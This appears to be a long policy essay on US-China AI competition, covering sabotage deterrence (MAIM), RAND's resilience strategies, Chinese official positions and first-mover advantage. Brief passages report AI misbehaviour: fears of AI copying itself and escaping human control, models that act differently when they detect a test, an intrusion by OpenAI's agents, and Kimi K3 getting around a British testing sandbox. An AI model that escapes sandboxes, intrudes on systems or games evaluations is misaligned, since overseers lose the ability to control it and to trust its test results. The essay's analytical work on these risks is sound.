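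Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently from MAD, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They say it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the attacker, because MAIM works by disabling a project and not by retaliation. They are right that anonymous sabotage can still make a sprint less attractive, but it could also lead the victim to blame the wrong country. And if MAD is not the model, its long record of success is not evidence for MAIM. Iran is a poor model too, because it had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

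Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Rehman and colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but they think that description fits the bid for dominance better. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, and military hackers need little justification to prepare attacks on them. On this view, governments will consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and they will do less harm if they have discussed the limits first. Norms could also change, as they did for mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

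This reply is persuasive if an attack is likely by default, but Mazarr doubts that it is. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country complete superiority. He also sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders believe such a moment is near. James Fearon argues that even a country with AGI could not safely invade a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons, so the rival has less reason to risk a war to stop the other country from building AGI. If Mazarr and Fearon are right, official threats of sabotage could create a fear that does not yet exist.

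Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would come to expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, there is a 60% chance that China would mount attacks that set the United States back at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down. That gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its supporters predict, and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they show that the conditions that lead to deterrence are much the same as those that lead to war.

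Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to cooperation. States are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it, and the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to allow inspections. In the repeated version of RAND's model, a country that has been cheated can respond only by racing too, which is useless if it is too far behind. Sabotage could still work in that case. But in Root's model, both countries end up sabotaging each other.

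Threats also have to come with a promise, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think the United States could earn some of that trust, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI systems. They admit that China would find such promises hard to believe if it were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, but if China had doubts, modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium would include promises not to attack each other's AI, and Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout would rely on resilience to make an attack less tempting.

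### Would shorter timelines make an attack more likely?

Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the long wait before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks faster progress would be safer if rivals could observe it. If the chance of a preventive attack were 1% a year, for example, the total risk would be about 18% over 20 years but only 2% over two years.

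That holds only if the yearly risk stays the same, and it might not. Two years would be as dangerous as 20 if the risk rose to nearly 10% a year. According to Miles Brundage, the risk could rise because a state that believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first. A short timeline would also leave less time to agree on red lines or set up inspections.

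China's temptation to attack also depends on the length of the takeoff. Delaney thinks China might not notice a very fast takeoff in time to respond, while in a very slow one it could keep up and would have no need to attack. It would be most tempted in a takeoff of months to years, which is the length Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Patell and Guest add that a sudden shift in power makes promises less reassuring. Penalties that would make a country keep its word today may seem trivial once it is far stronger, and by then it may have different leaders. A rival that expects to catch up only needs to trust those promises for a few years.

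Mueller thinks the speed of progress matters less than what leaders believe about it. China's leaders may be content to let the Americans get to AGI first and then copy them, in which case sabotage would only damage the research they hoped to exploit. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Burdette and Demelash of RAND, examines the pressures towards an attack. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, the paper finds that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks among those who consider it most likely and Burdette among those who consider it least likely.

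MAIM can work only if governments believe that superintelligence could be decisive. Otherwise they will not threaten to stop a rival's sprint or be deterred from their own. But the same belief would make an attack seem worth the risk. An attack is probably most likely if leaders become convinced of the stakes shortly before a rapid takeoff and have no reliable way to check what the other side is doing. Shorter timelines make that combination more likely, even though they leave fewer years in which a war could start.

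## RAND's proposals for stability at any pace

Several RAND researchers have proposed ways to make the rivalry between the United States and China safer however fast AI develops. Their approach differs from acceleration, pacing, a moratorium and MAIM, which are all attempts to control how fast the most dangerous AI arrives. Most of the RAND proposals rely on *resilience*, the ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it.

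### Riding out the transition

To *ride out* a nuclear attack is to absorb it and still be able to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy. They worry that a government may take extreme risks to avoid coming second if it expects that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. RAND's exercises give some support to this concern. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes simulated crises in which a mock National Security Advisor asks participants how the United States should respond to news about AGI. The participants' willingness to risk a dangerous confrontation depended partly on whether they believed in a first-mover advantage.

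Rideout has two parts. The first would protect the American AI ecosystem, meaning the data centres, power supplies and skilled people that AI development depends on. A rival gains less from sabotage if the damage is limited and the victim recovers quickly. The second would counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. If China built a system that could break into American air defences, for example, the United States would try to find and fix the weakness before China could exploit it. A government confident it could do this would have less reason to attack a Chinese lab just because it suspected such a system was coming.

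RAND's proposals draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s, many American bombers stood on a few air bases, where a surprise attack might have destroyed them. The superpowers later put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, which gave each a secure second strike.

The parallel is incomplete, because a surviving data centre cannot destroy the attacker's cities as a surviving missile can. Mueller's earlier essay, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to discourage an attack on AGI development: make it likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something better than attacking, such as transparency or shared technology. Well-protected data centres make an attack likely to fail even if nobody can identify the attacker, whereas a government can retaliate only if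 it knows whom to blame.

Frelinger and Mueller want Rideout to keep the United States' long-term options open, so leaders who adopted it could still decide later to speed up, slow down or negotiate. They say it is neither a plan to win the race nor a plan to slow it down. A plan to win assumes that America will finish first, that its advantage will come quickly and last, and that no rival will attack in the meantime. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous and otherwise rather critical review of Rideout, agrees that such a plan relies on these assumptions. Rideout is supposed to be useful even if some of them are false. It would not restrict development either, since one of its aims is to avoid disrupting American technological progress.

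### The four elements of Resilient Equilibrium

Michael Mazarr tentatively proposes a Resilient Equilibrium, which adds diplomacy and intelligence gathering to resilience. The proposal depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly. He argues that biology and strategic decision-making are too complex and subject to chance for even a very intelligent system to master at once. Scientists would have to validate its discoveries, and factories would have to make what it designed. He also thinks researchers will need new training methods that go beyond today's language models, which would make progress even more uneven.

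If that is right, the main danger is a series of separate emergencies. Somebody might use AI to invent a lethal pathogen or to attack a power grid, or a model might cause serious harm that nobody intended. Another great power would cause few of these, and bombing its data centres would do little to prevent them.

The first element of Mazarr's strategy is restraint and reassurance. Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would be open about its military posture and refrain from using new AI capabilities to dominate others. If China feared attack less, it would have less reason to hide its work, rush to finish before an attack, or strike first. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and treats the promises as a base for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists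 who might use AI to make biological weapons. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judges that the prospects for talks improved after Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 (CNAS 2026).

The second element, intelligence and awareness, would reduce the need to assume the worst. If American agencies could tell that a Chinese breakthrough was at least a year away, Washington would not have to rush for fear that it was a month away. Good intelligence would also help establish the cause of a disaster. If hospital computers failed across the United States, a government that could quickly trace the fault to a criminal gang or one of its own AI systems would be less likely to retaliate against China.

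Mazarr's third element, continued investment, is meant to keep either side from panicking. A country that is roughly level with its rival has little reason to gamble on sabotage or an untested system. The investment would fund the use of AI throughout the economy as well as better models, so a country could keep up without matching every advance at the frontier.

The strategy centres on resilience. For AI infrastructure, Mazarr lists measures such as dispersal, concealment, stronger defences and spare capacity. These reduce what an attacker could gain from a first strike and help preserve the victim's ability to retaliate by a range of means. For society as a whole, he wants much better cybersecurity, trained citizens, disaster recovery plans and essential services that keep running when some of their systems fail. A government confident that the country will still function after an AI-enabled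 attack can wait for better information in a crisis.

Two of these elements conflict, because if both countries hide their data centres, each will know less about the other. The nuclear rivals partly solved this problem by using satellites to count missile submarines as shipyards built them, although nobody could reliably find the submarines at sea. Similarly, a government might disclose how much computing power it had but not where it kept its reserves. The other side would still not learn what the computers were doing, which is what it would most want to know.

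### Whether the danger lies in the wait or in the race

The collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND published with Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, contains opposing views on the source of the instability. Kreps fears the wait for AGI more than its arrival, partly because she sees AGI as a tool for understanding crises. A well-designed system might show a government how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would affect other economies. Governments and companies could build separate simulations that used common assumptions and reported results in the same form. If rivals made similar predictions about a move's consequences, they would be less likely to go to war by mistake.

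Kreps's argument requires enough transparency for others to follow a developer's progress, for example through published test results and the size of its computing facilities. She admits that this raises a prisoner's dilemma of its own, because an open country could lose ground to a secretive one. Governments might also trust a flawed simulation too much, and errors could accumulate over a long chain of decisions.

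Brundage thinks the race itself is the danger. He argues that the strongest reason to consider an AI system safe has been that it was not clever enough to do much harm, and that rapid progress is removing that reason before companies have a reliable replacement. He also says the leading companies are far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their models. A sprint could therefore produce a dangerous system that a less careful rival then steals.

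Much depends on whether fierce competition allows the transparency that Kreps wants. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the company redacted before publication, suggests that it allows some, but not much. A Chinese official could learn from the published version that research had sped up, but little about how.

In the same collection, Fearon doubts that AGI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Defenders could use decoys, move their weapons unpredictably, disconnect their control systems from outside networks and keep alternative ways to deliver a warhead. No attacker could test a plan against all these measures under real conditions. Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself. If he is right, the civilian half of Mazarr's resilience programme matters more than the protection of data centres.

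### Accidents as a competitive problem

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that spending on resilience can help a country compete, though it may look like a handicap to anyone concerned only with winning the race. Jackson, also of RAND, borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow the idea of *normal accidents*, failures that are bound to happen in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee every way small faults will combine. AI agents will add unpredictable behaviour to such systems and act faster than people can respond. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only one in five firms already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

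Jackson compares the development of advanced AI to a sprint, and the years of using it afterwards to a marathon. The winner of the marathon is the country with the largest benefits after subtracting the cost of accidents and misuse. In one of Jackson's illustrations, a runner-up starts later but has accident costs 5% lower than the winner's, and eventually overtakes. The illustration has no figures, but the arithmetic is simple. Let b be the yearly benefit each country gets from AI, c the winner's yearly accident costs, and T its head start. The runner-up draws level after a time

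$$t = T\,\frac{b - 0.95c}{0.05c}$$

counted from when the winner begins. With a benefit of 100 a year and a head start of one year, the results are:

| Winner's accident costs per year | Years until the runner-up draws level |
|---|---|
| 20 | 81 |
| 50 | 21 |
| 90 | 3.2 |
| 98 | 1.4 |

A small advantage in resilience therefore matters little when accidents do little damage, but a great deal when the damage cancels out most of the benefits. If the winner suffered 102 in damage a year against benefits of 100, it would have a net loss of 2, while the runner-up would have a net gain of about 3. The runner-up may also have less debt, since American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the sprint.

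The calculation treats AI's benefits as equal in both countries once both have it. That would be wrong if the winner could use AGI to keep extending its lead or to impose its will on the runner-up, as the most committed advocates of speed expect. The calculation also leaves out accidents that cross borders. These are common in the worse of Jackson's four scenarios, where one country's carelessness can harm the other even if the other is careful.

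Jackson finds that the US and Chinese national AI strategies both provide for managing risk, but that neither treats risk management as a source of national advantage. Many of Jackson's recommended measures are cheap and require no agreement with anyone. Companies can limit how quickly an AI agent may act and which systems it may enter. Power companies can keep the ability to run the grid without AI. Data centre operators can make sure they are able to shut down one faulty system without cutting off other customers, because an operator who can only turn off everything may hesitate too long.

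### Resilience can also make speed more attractive

If accidents do less harm, a government has less to fear from hurrying. RAND's model of the race shows how this could backfire. In the earlier example, the expected benefit of speed (g) was 12 and the shared cost of haste (c) was 20, so two countries that trusted each other could both hold back. Suppose better defences halve the cost of haste to 10. The benefit of speed now exceeds the cost, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. Each can expect 60, which is better than the 50 from racing without the defences but worse than the 70 from holding back together.

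Resilience can reduce the benefit of speed too, by making countries less afraid of coming second. If it also halves the gap between first and second place, g falls to 6. A country then needs to be 60% confident that its rival will be cautious before it holds back, as it did at the start. Resilience makes mutual caution easier only if it reduces the first-mover advantage proportionally more than it reduces the shared danger.

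This gives some reason to prefer plans that keep a country secure and independent after its rival reaches AGI, because they mainly reduce the fear of coming second. Measures that only limit the damage from accidents mainly reduce the fear of going fast. They still save lives and money when accidents happen, and it would be wrong to leave hospitals unprotected just to frighten governments into caution. But a country that invested only in these measures might make a race more likely as well as safer.

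### If capability jumped suddenly

A sudden jump in AI capability would most disrupt the part of Rideout that counters new weapons. If a countermeasure takes a year to design and install, the defenders are two generations behind when markedly better AI appears every six months, and twelve behind when it appears every month. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani warn that a very fast takeoff could open "windows of vulnerability" before a country's rivals have time to adapt.

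Protection would be more reliable if it did not depend on knowing the threat in advance. Hand controls at a water plant, for example, work against any cyberattack that disables the computers. Nuclear weapons would also continue to deter an attack for some time. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that an attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning and track and destroy every missile submarine within minutes. If a country had 600 warheads, an attack that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30, enough to devastate the attacker's largest cities. Delaney adds that a jump large enough to catch China unawares would be surprising, since progress has been fairly steady so far.

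Nuclear weapons may not protect a country indefinitely. The *AI Frontiers* article warns that a large enough gap in AI could undermine deterrence, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that nuclear weapons only give a state time. The state would have to use that time to protect its weapons against ever better AI, and it would need comparable AI to do so. This is a good argument against relying on resilience alone, but a weaker objection to Resilient Equilibrium, which includes continued investment for much the same reason.

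Mazarr's claim that progress will be uneven is less reassuring than his claim that it will be gradual. Uneven progress makes it unlikely that one country will become superior at everything in a single step, but a breakthrough in one field might be enough. In his Senate testimony, Mitre gave the example of AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that it made possible a "splendid first cyber strike". Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change his picture. The recent acceleration at Anthropic means that the small steps are coming closer together, though it does not show that such a threshold is near.

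The Cold War rivals also had years to adapt. The first American missile submarine went on patrol in 1960, fifteen years after the bombing of Hiroshima. An essay listed on RAND's *Research and Commentary* page argues that the United States and its rivals will have less time to adapt to AGI, so they may have to build their security arrangements in advance. That weakens the claim that resilience works at any pace. New power lines, spare equipment and trained staff take years to put in place, so a country would have more of them ready if the race were slower.

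### When protection looks like preparation

*Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing could see American resilience measures as preparation for a breakout rather than as defence. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with missile defence. In 1972 they agreed to limit it, partly because a country able to shield its cities might feel free to attack first. Well-protected submarines caused less alarm because their main use was retaliation.

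Data centres do not fit on either side of that distinction. A country has every right to protect them, but they are also where it would build superintelligence. If American data centres became impossible to sabotage, China could no longer stop an American sprint. Supporters of MAIM would see this as a loss of deterrence, while Mazarr thinks it would remove the temptation to attack. He is probably right if Chinese leaders expect gradual progress, but if they expect a decisive leap, they might attack before the protection is complete.

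Other measures should cause less alarm. A backup control room at a power station or a better plan for treating the victims of a pathogen would not help the United States build superintelligence. Network security falls between these and the more alarming measures, because patches that keep out criminals also keep out Chinese military hackers, who might be part of China's plan for retaliation. The United States could reduce suspicion by starting with civilian protection and sharing some of its methods with China. It would give up little by sharing accident procedures, since a Chinese accident could harm Americans too.

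Continued investment creates a similar difficulty for reassurance. Suppose each government can accept being up to six months behind. If both knew the exact gap, any gap smaller than that would satisfy them both. But if their estimates could be wrong by nine months, a country that seemed level might be nine months behind. To be safe, it would have to seem at least three months ahead, and two countries following this rule would keep trying to overtake each other. Investment is therefore compatible with reassurance only if intelligence is good, or if a government believes it could survive being well behind.

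Mazarr speaks of staying even, which could satisfy both countries. But he also says that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and a policy of staying ahead could not satisfy both. Washington would have to explain which policy it was following and show this by its conduct. Even if Washington failed to do so, the promise not to attack would still have some value, because China could race without also fearing a strike on its laboratories.

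### Agreement on aims and disagreement on means

RAND has no single position on these questions, and its researchers disagree substantially. Mitre and Predd describe its AGI programme as fuelled by debate and disagreement. Mazarr expects mutual restraint to be workable, while in Root's basic game each country does best by sabotaging the other. Mitre lists a sudden wonder weapon first among his five national security problems, but Mazarr doubts that any single advance will bring lasting dominance. Frelinger and Mueller try not to depend on either forecast.

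In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for aims that people on different sides could share. They argue that humanity can enjoy the benefits of AI only if people can live alongside it while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and if the world has a security system stable enough to let them arrange this. These conditions depend on each other, because governments that fear an imminent attack will not pause to decide how much authority to give machines, and peace between states would be worth much less if people had already lost control to AI.

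This diagnosis has some readers in China, where Fudan University in Shanghai published a Chinese version. In its introduction, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan (2026) singles out the idea that the two countries share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". Yuan calls this a limited but meaningful basis for cooperation. But the shared interest doesn't settle how fast to develop AI, since Americans who fear Chinese domination could cite it as a reason to hurry, while those who fear losing control of AI could cite it as a reason to wait.

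*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026), another RAND publication, would narrow that choice. National leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but they also have a duty not to expose anyone, of any nationality, to grave harm. Cibralic argues that leaders should rule out strategies that carry too high a risk of irreversible catastrophe and pursue national advantage only through those that remain, rather than simply weigh the two duties against each other. A country could then use resilience to prepare for disasters it could recover from, but not to justify a pace of development that carried too high a risk of a disaster nobody could recover from.

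## How Chinese officials and experts see the race

Chinese officials talk mostly about putting AI to use, whereas the White House talks about winning. Their policy of adding AI to existing industries is called "AI+". On November 3, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, promised a fuller set of AI+ policies and detailed plans for key industries, according to Sina's *国家发改委* (2026). Later that month, the market regulator announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) counts 49 for particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and describes such standards as a way to spread AI at scale. These standards may help factories adopt AI, but they do little to bring AGI closer.

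If Beijing cares more about the wide use of AI than about building AGI first, it sees less advantage in moving first, which makes caution easier in RAND's model. But a country can pursue both goals, and revenue from customers who use AI at work can help fund a developer's next model.

### A law in preparation

China still has no dedicated national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes. At the November press conference, Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one. National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reports that safety standards and ethical rules would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, and that the government would press developers to disclose risks and report safety incidents. Officials would review the rules regularly because AI changes so quickly.

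Wang also wants to make compliance easier for companies through transition periods, help with the cost, and "regulatory sandboxes" in which they could test products with more room for error. China would also keep encouraging open AI development, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). None of the measures Wang listed would limit the pace of development. Standards for the whole life cycle could in principle restrict training, as Amodei's proposed law would, but that depends largely on what officials write into them.

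Chinese regulators have taken the risk of losing control of AI seriously for some time. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to a safety framework of September 2024, overseen by the internet regulator. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour, and in July Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

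The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects more such official statements. The institute wants a treaty and was looking for encouraging signs, so its collection is better evidence that Chinese officials make such statements than that they make them often.

### The *Qiushi* essay

The starkest warning came in Qing Yuan's (2026) essay on the challenges of governing AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. It appeared on November 16, 2026, in *Qiushi*, which Trivium China (2026) describes as the Communist Party's top theory journal. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

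*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. An expert's explanation of the 2025 framework, published earlier on the internet regulator's website, had already referred to threats to human survival. On November 27 *Qiushi*'s website ran the passage again in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). Its editors evidently did not consider the warning a mistake, but the reprint is not a separate piece of evidence.

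The essay's weight is uncertain. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and Qing Yuan gives more space to fake recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries.

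Other senior officials have different priorities. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that did not mention extinction. His first concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could upset social stability, and his second was cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

Like Amodei, Qing Yuan describes technology as running ahead of governance, but Qing Yuan wants to close the gap by making governance faster and does not ask anyone to slow down. AI tools would help to find vulnerabilities, assess risks and respond to emergencies, so that innovation and risk control could advance together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this amounts to speeding up safety research instead of holding capability back. It would work if the safety tools improved as fast as the models. Otherwise, keeping the two in step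 would require a slowdown, a case Qing Yuan does not discuss.

### Why "slow down" can sound like "stay behind"

Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. According to Qing Yuan, the resulting distrust makes it hard for great powers to cooperate on military AI or assess risks together.

Many Chinese commentators see American calls for a slowdown as part of the same pattern. An editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial also argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control.

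The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that American companies would want a slowdown because Chinese models are improving fast, which makes it harder to stay ahead. Ma does not expect the companies to slow down themselves, saying, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." In RAND's model, a country that believed this about its rival would race.

In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the researcher Zhang Xiaorong argues that the leading companies want to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers. The newspaper notes that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion from a share sale, and that the company had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years. To support the argument, the newspaper also quotes the charge of regulatory capture made by David Sacks, an American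 opponent of a slowdown.

The spending shows that Anthropic does not plan to stop, but it shows less about pace, because a company can use the same computers to serve customers or study safety. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model by six weeks is a small counterexample to Ma's prediction.

It is hard to know how widely people in China share these suspicions. In a state newspaper, Qi quotes a telecom analyst and two trade researchers. Their remarks are probably better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what Chinese AI researchers think. Still, even a reader who wasn't hostile could see containment in an essay that asked for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China.

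Even a sincere and equal offer could look bad to the country behind. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is six months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. The effect of an agreement depends on its form:

| What the two countries agree | When China reaches today's American level | American lead at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After 6 months | 6 months |
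| Both go at half speed | After 12 months | 12 months |
| Both stop | Not while the agreement lasts | The gap stays as it is |
| Neither goes beyond today's American level | After 6 months | None |

If both countries halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but China needs twice as long to reach the current American level. A total stop would keep China in second place for as long as it lasted, and only a limit on capability that applied to both countries would let China catch up.

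### Terms that might answer the suspicion

The ceiling solves China's problem but would require the United States to give up its lead. A compromise might set the ceiling somewhat above today's American level, so that American labs could still advance while Chinese labs closed part of the gap. Export controls complicate this, because if China could not get enough chips to reach the ceiling, its officials would have reason to see the agreement as equivalent to a freeze. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, although Amodei and others would object that the extra chips would also help China race if the agreement collapsed.

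China's stated terms are partly about status. In September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that relations with the United States should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and that the UN should have a central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). Giving China a role in writing international rules would address Zhang's complaint about barriers. It would be a smaller concession for Washington than giving up chip controls, but would not by itself let China catch up.

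Qing Yuan would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust through projects with visible results. This might help, but the two governments could cooperate on such projects for years without learning anything about each other's training runs.

Sheehan suggests exchanges on more specific problems, such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. He said in Washington in October that the best near-term outcome may be something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Such exchanges would not require China to accept second place. At the same event, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution stressed that these exchanges need a "green light from the top in China", so official talks are more useful than their modest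 agenda might suggest.

Chinese officials ask for some cooperation on safety. In November, according to Sina, Wang said no single company, industry or country could solve the problem alone, and called for joint safety standards and shared warnings about vulnerabilities. As an example, Wang cited a Chinese model that had helped in the response to an international incident. This was probably Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used to investigate an intrusion by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful.

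### Is China racing toward AGI?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They point to what China says and does, "at any rate in public", and to the lack of the tight secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors may believe the story, while others, including technology companies that lobby on the subject, may be exaggerating the threat from China.

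Some Chinese officials and experts also talk about a race. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, describes an escalating "model race" in which Chinese companies are closing the gap, and calls the electricity supply of data centres a new battlefield. In *Qiushi* in April, Chen Yixin listed the great powers' technology contest among six kinds of threat to China, according to Trivium China. But Zhou is writing about benchmark scores, prices and power stations. Companies can compete to sell better models without necessarily racing to build AGI, so this evidence does little to weaken Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim about superintelligence.

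The blogger jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That position would be unstable, because a model that can train itself is a likely route from AGI to superintelligence. A company could start a fast takeoff this way even if nobody in the government had planned one.

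Chinese scholars also write about AGI and superintelligence. The *2025 Annual Overview & Action Recommendations* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, covers several paths to AGI, along with open models and wider applications. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang et al., 2026), from Fudan University, discusses artificial superintelligence, and its contributors include a member of the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Beijing can therefore consult people who know these subjects well, whatever policy it chooses.

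Government plans call for both technological breakthroughs and wider use of new technologies. At the November press conference, officials promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in key technologies, and expected the output of emerging industries to double to more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. They also announced a first batch of 136 projects to put new technologies to use. But these plans cover many industries besides AI, and an output target does not show how much money goes to AGI. Even a figure for AI spending would reveal little about that, because a data centre can train a frontier model one month and run factory software the next. The share of computing power used for the largest training runs would be more informative.

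China's open-weight strategy is some of the best evidence that it is not racing for exclusive power. A government that expected its companies' best models to bring military dominance would be unlikely to let them give those models away. 凤凰网 reports that Chinese models account for 17.1% of open-model downloads, while Global Times puts their share of downloads on Hugging Face at 41%, but both sources place China ahead of the United States.

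But openness also suits a country that is behind. Free models win foreign users and, as Zhou points out, threaten the profits American companies make from closed models. Those profits help fund the American lead.

The policy could also change. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Such limits might mean Beijing has begun to see the models as strategic assets. They might also be a safety measure, since Chinese models can misbehave too. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, got around a British testing sandbox in August.

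### Hidden or changing aims

A government that was secretly racing would have good reason to deny it, so reassuring statements are weak evidence. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is secretly racing, and Beijing then calls for safe and shared development. If Beijing would do this 90% of the time when not racing and 80% of the time when racing, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 28%. A step that is harder for a racing government to take, such as opening its largest training runs to foreign inspectors, would be stronger evidence. If Beijing would do that 50% of the time when not racing and 10% of the time when racing, the estimate should fall from 30% to about 8%.

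*Qiushi*'s warning is some evidence that people close to the leadership think the shared danger is large. But even if the warning is sincere, readers can infer little from it about whether China would hold back, because that also depends on what Beijing expects Washington to do.

Beijing's aims may also be changing or unsettled. In April Chen wrote that the war between the United States, Israel and Iran showed that AI would have a tremendous impact on future warfare. In September he called American models such as Anthropic's Mythos serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Fears like these could lead China to seek limits on AI or to build stronger models of its own. China could also make the American story of a race come true by believing it, as Rendall and colleagues fear.

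## How much being first is worth and how much danger speed adds

Whatever Beijing intends, the choice between speed and caution depends heavily on how large the first-mover advantage is and how much danger haste adds to whatever danger AGI would bring at any speed. Nobody has measured either, though there is some evidence on both.

The value of being first and the danger of speed both appear in the list of five hard national security problems that Mitre presented to the Senate, which came from a 2025 RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd. AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon", or more gradually change what makes countries powerful. It might teach people without expert knowledge to build dangerous weapons, or become an independent actor that resists human control. The pursuit of AGI might also make the world unstable.

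A wonder weapon is the only clear advantage a country would gain by building AGI a few months before its rival. Amateurs using AGI to cause harm and AI that people can't control would be problems however long AGI took to build, so they are reasons to delay only if people would use the extra time to prepare.

### How a head start might become power

Trump told world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). Here "super intelligence" means AI in general.

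The claim is most plausible for cyberattacks. A new aircraft needs factories and trained pilots, but a government could use a new way of breaking into networks almost as soon as a model found it. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI-assisted attack that leaves the victim unable to strike back through cyberspace. But the victim might still have nuclear weapons, and James Fearon doubts whether AGI could disable them.

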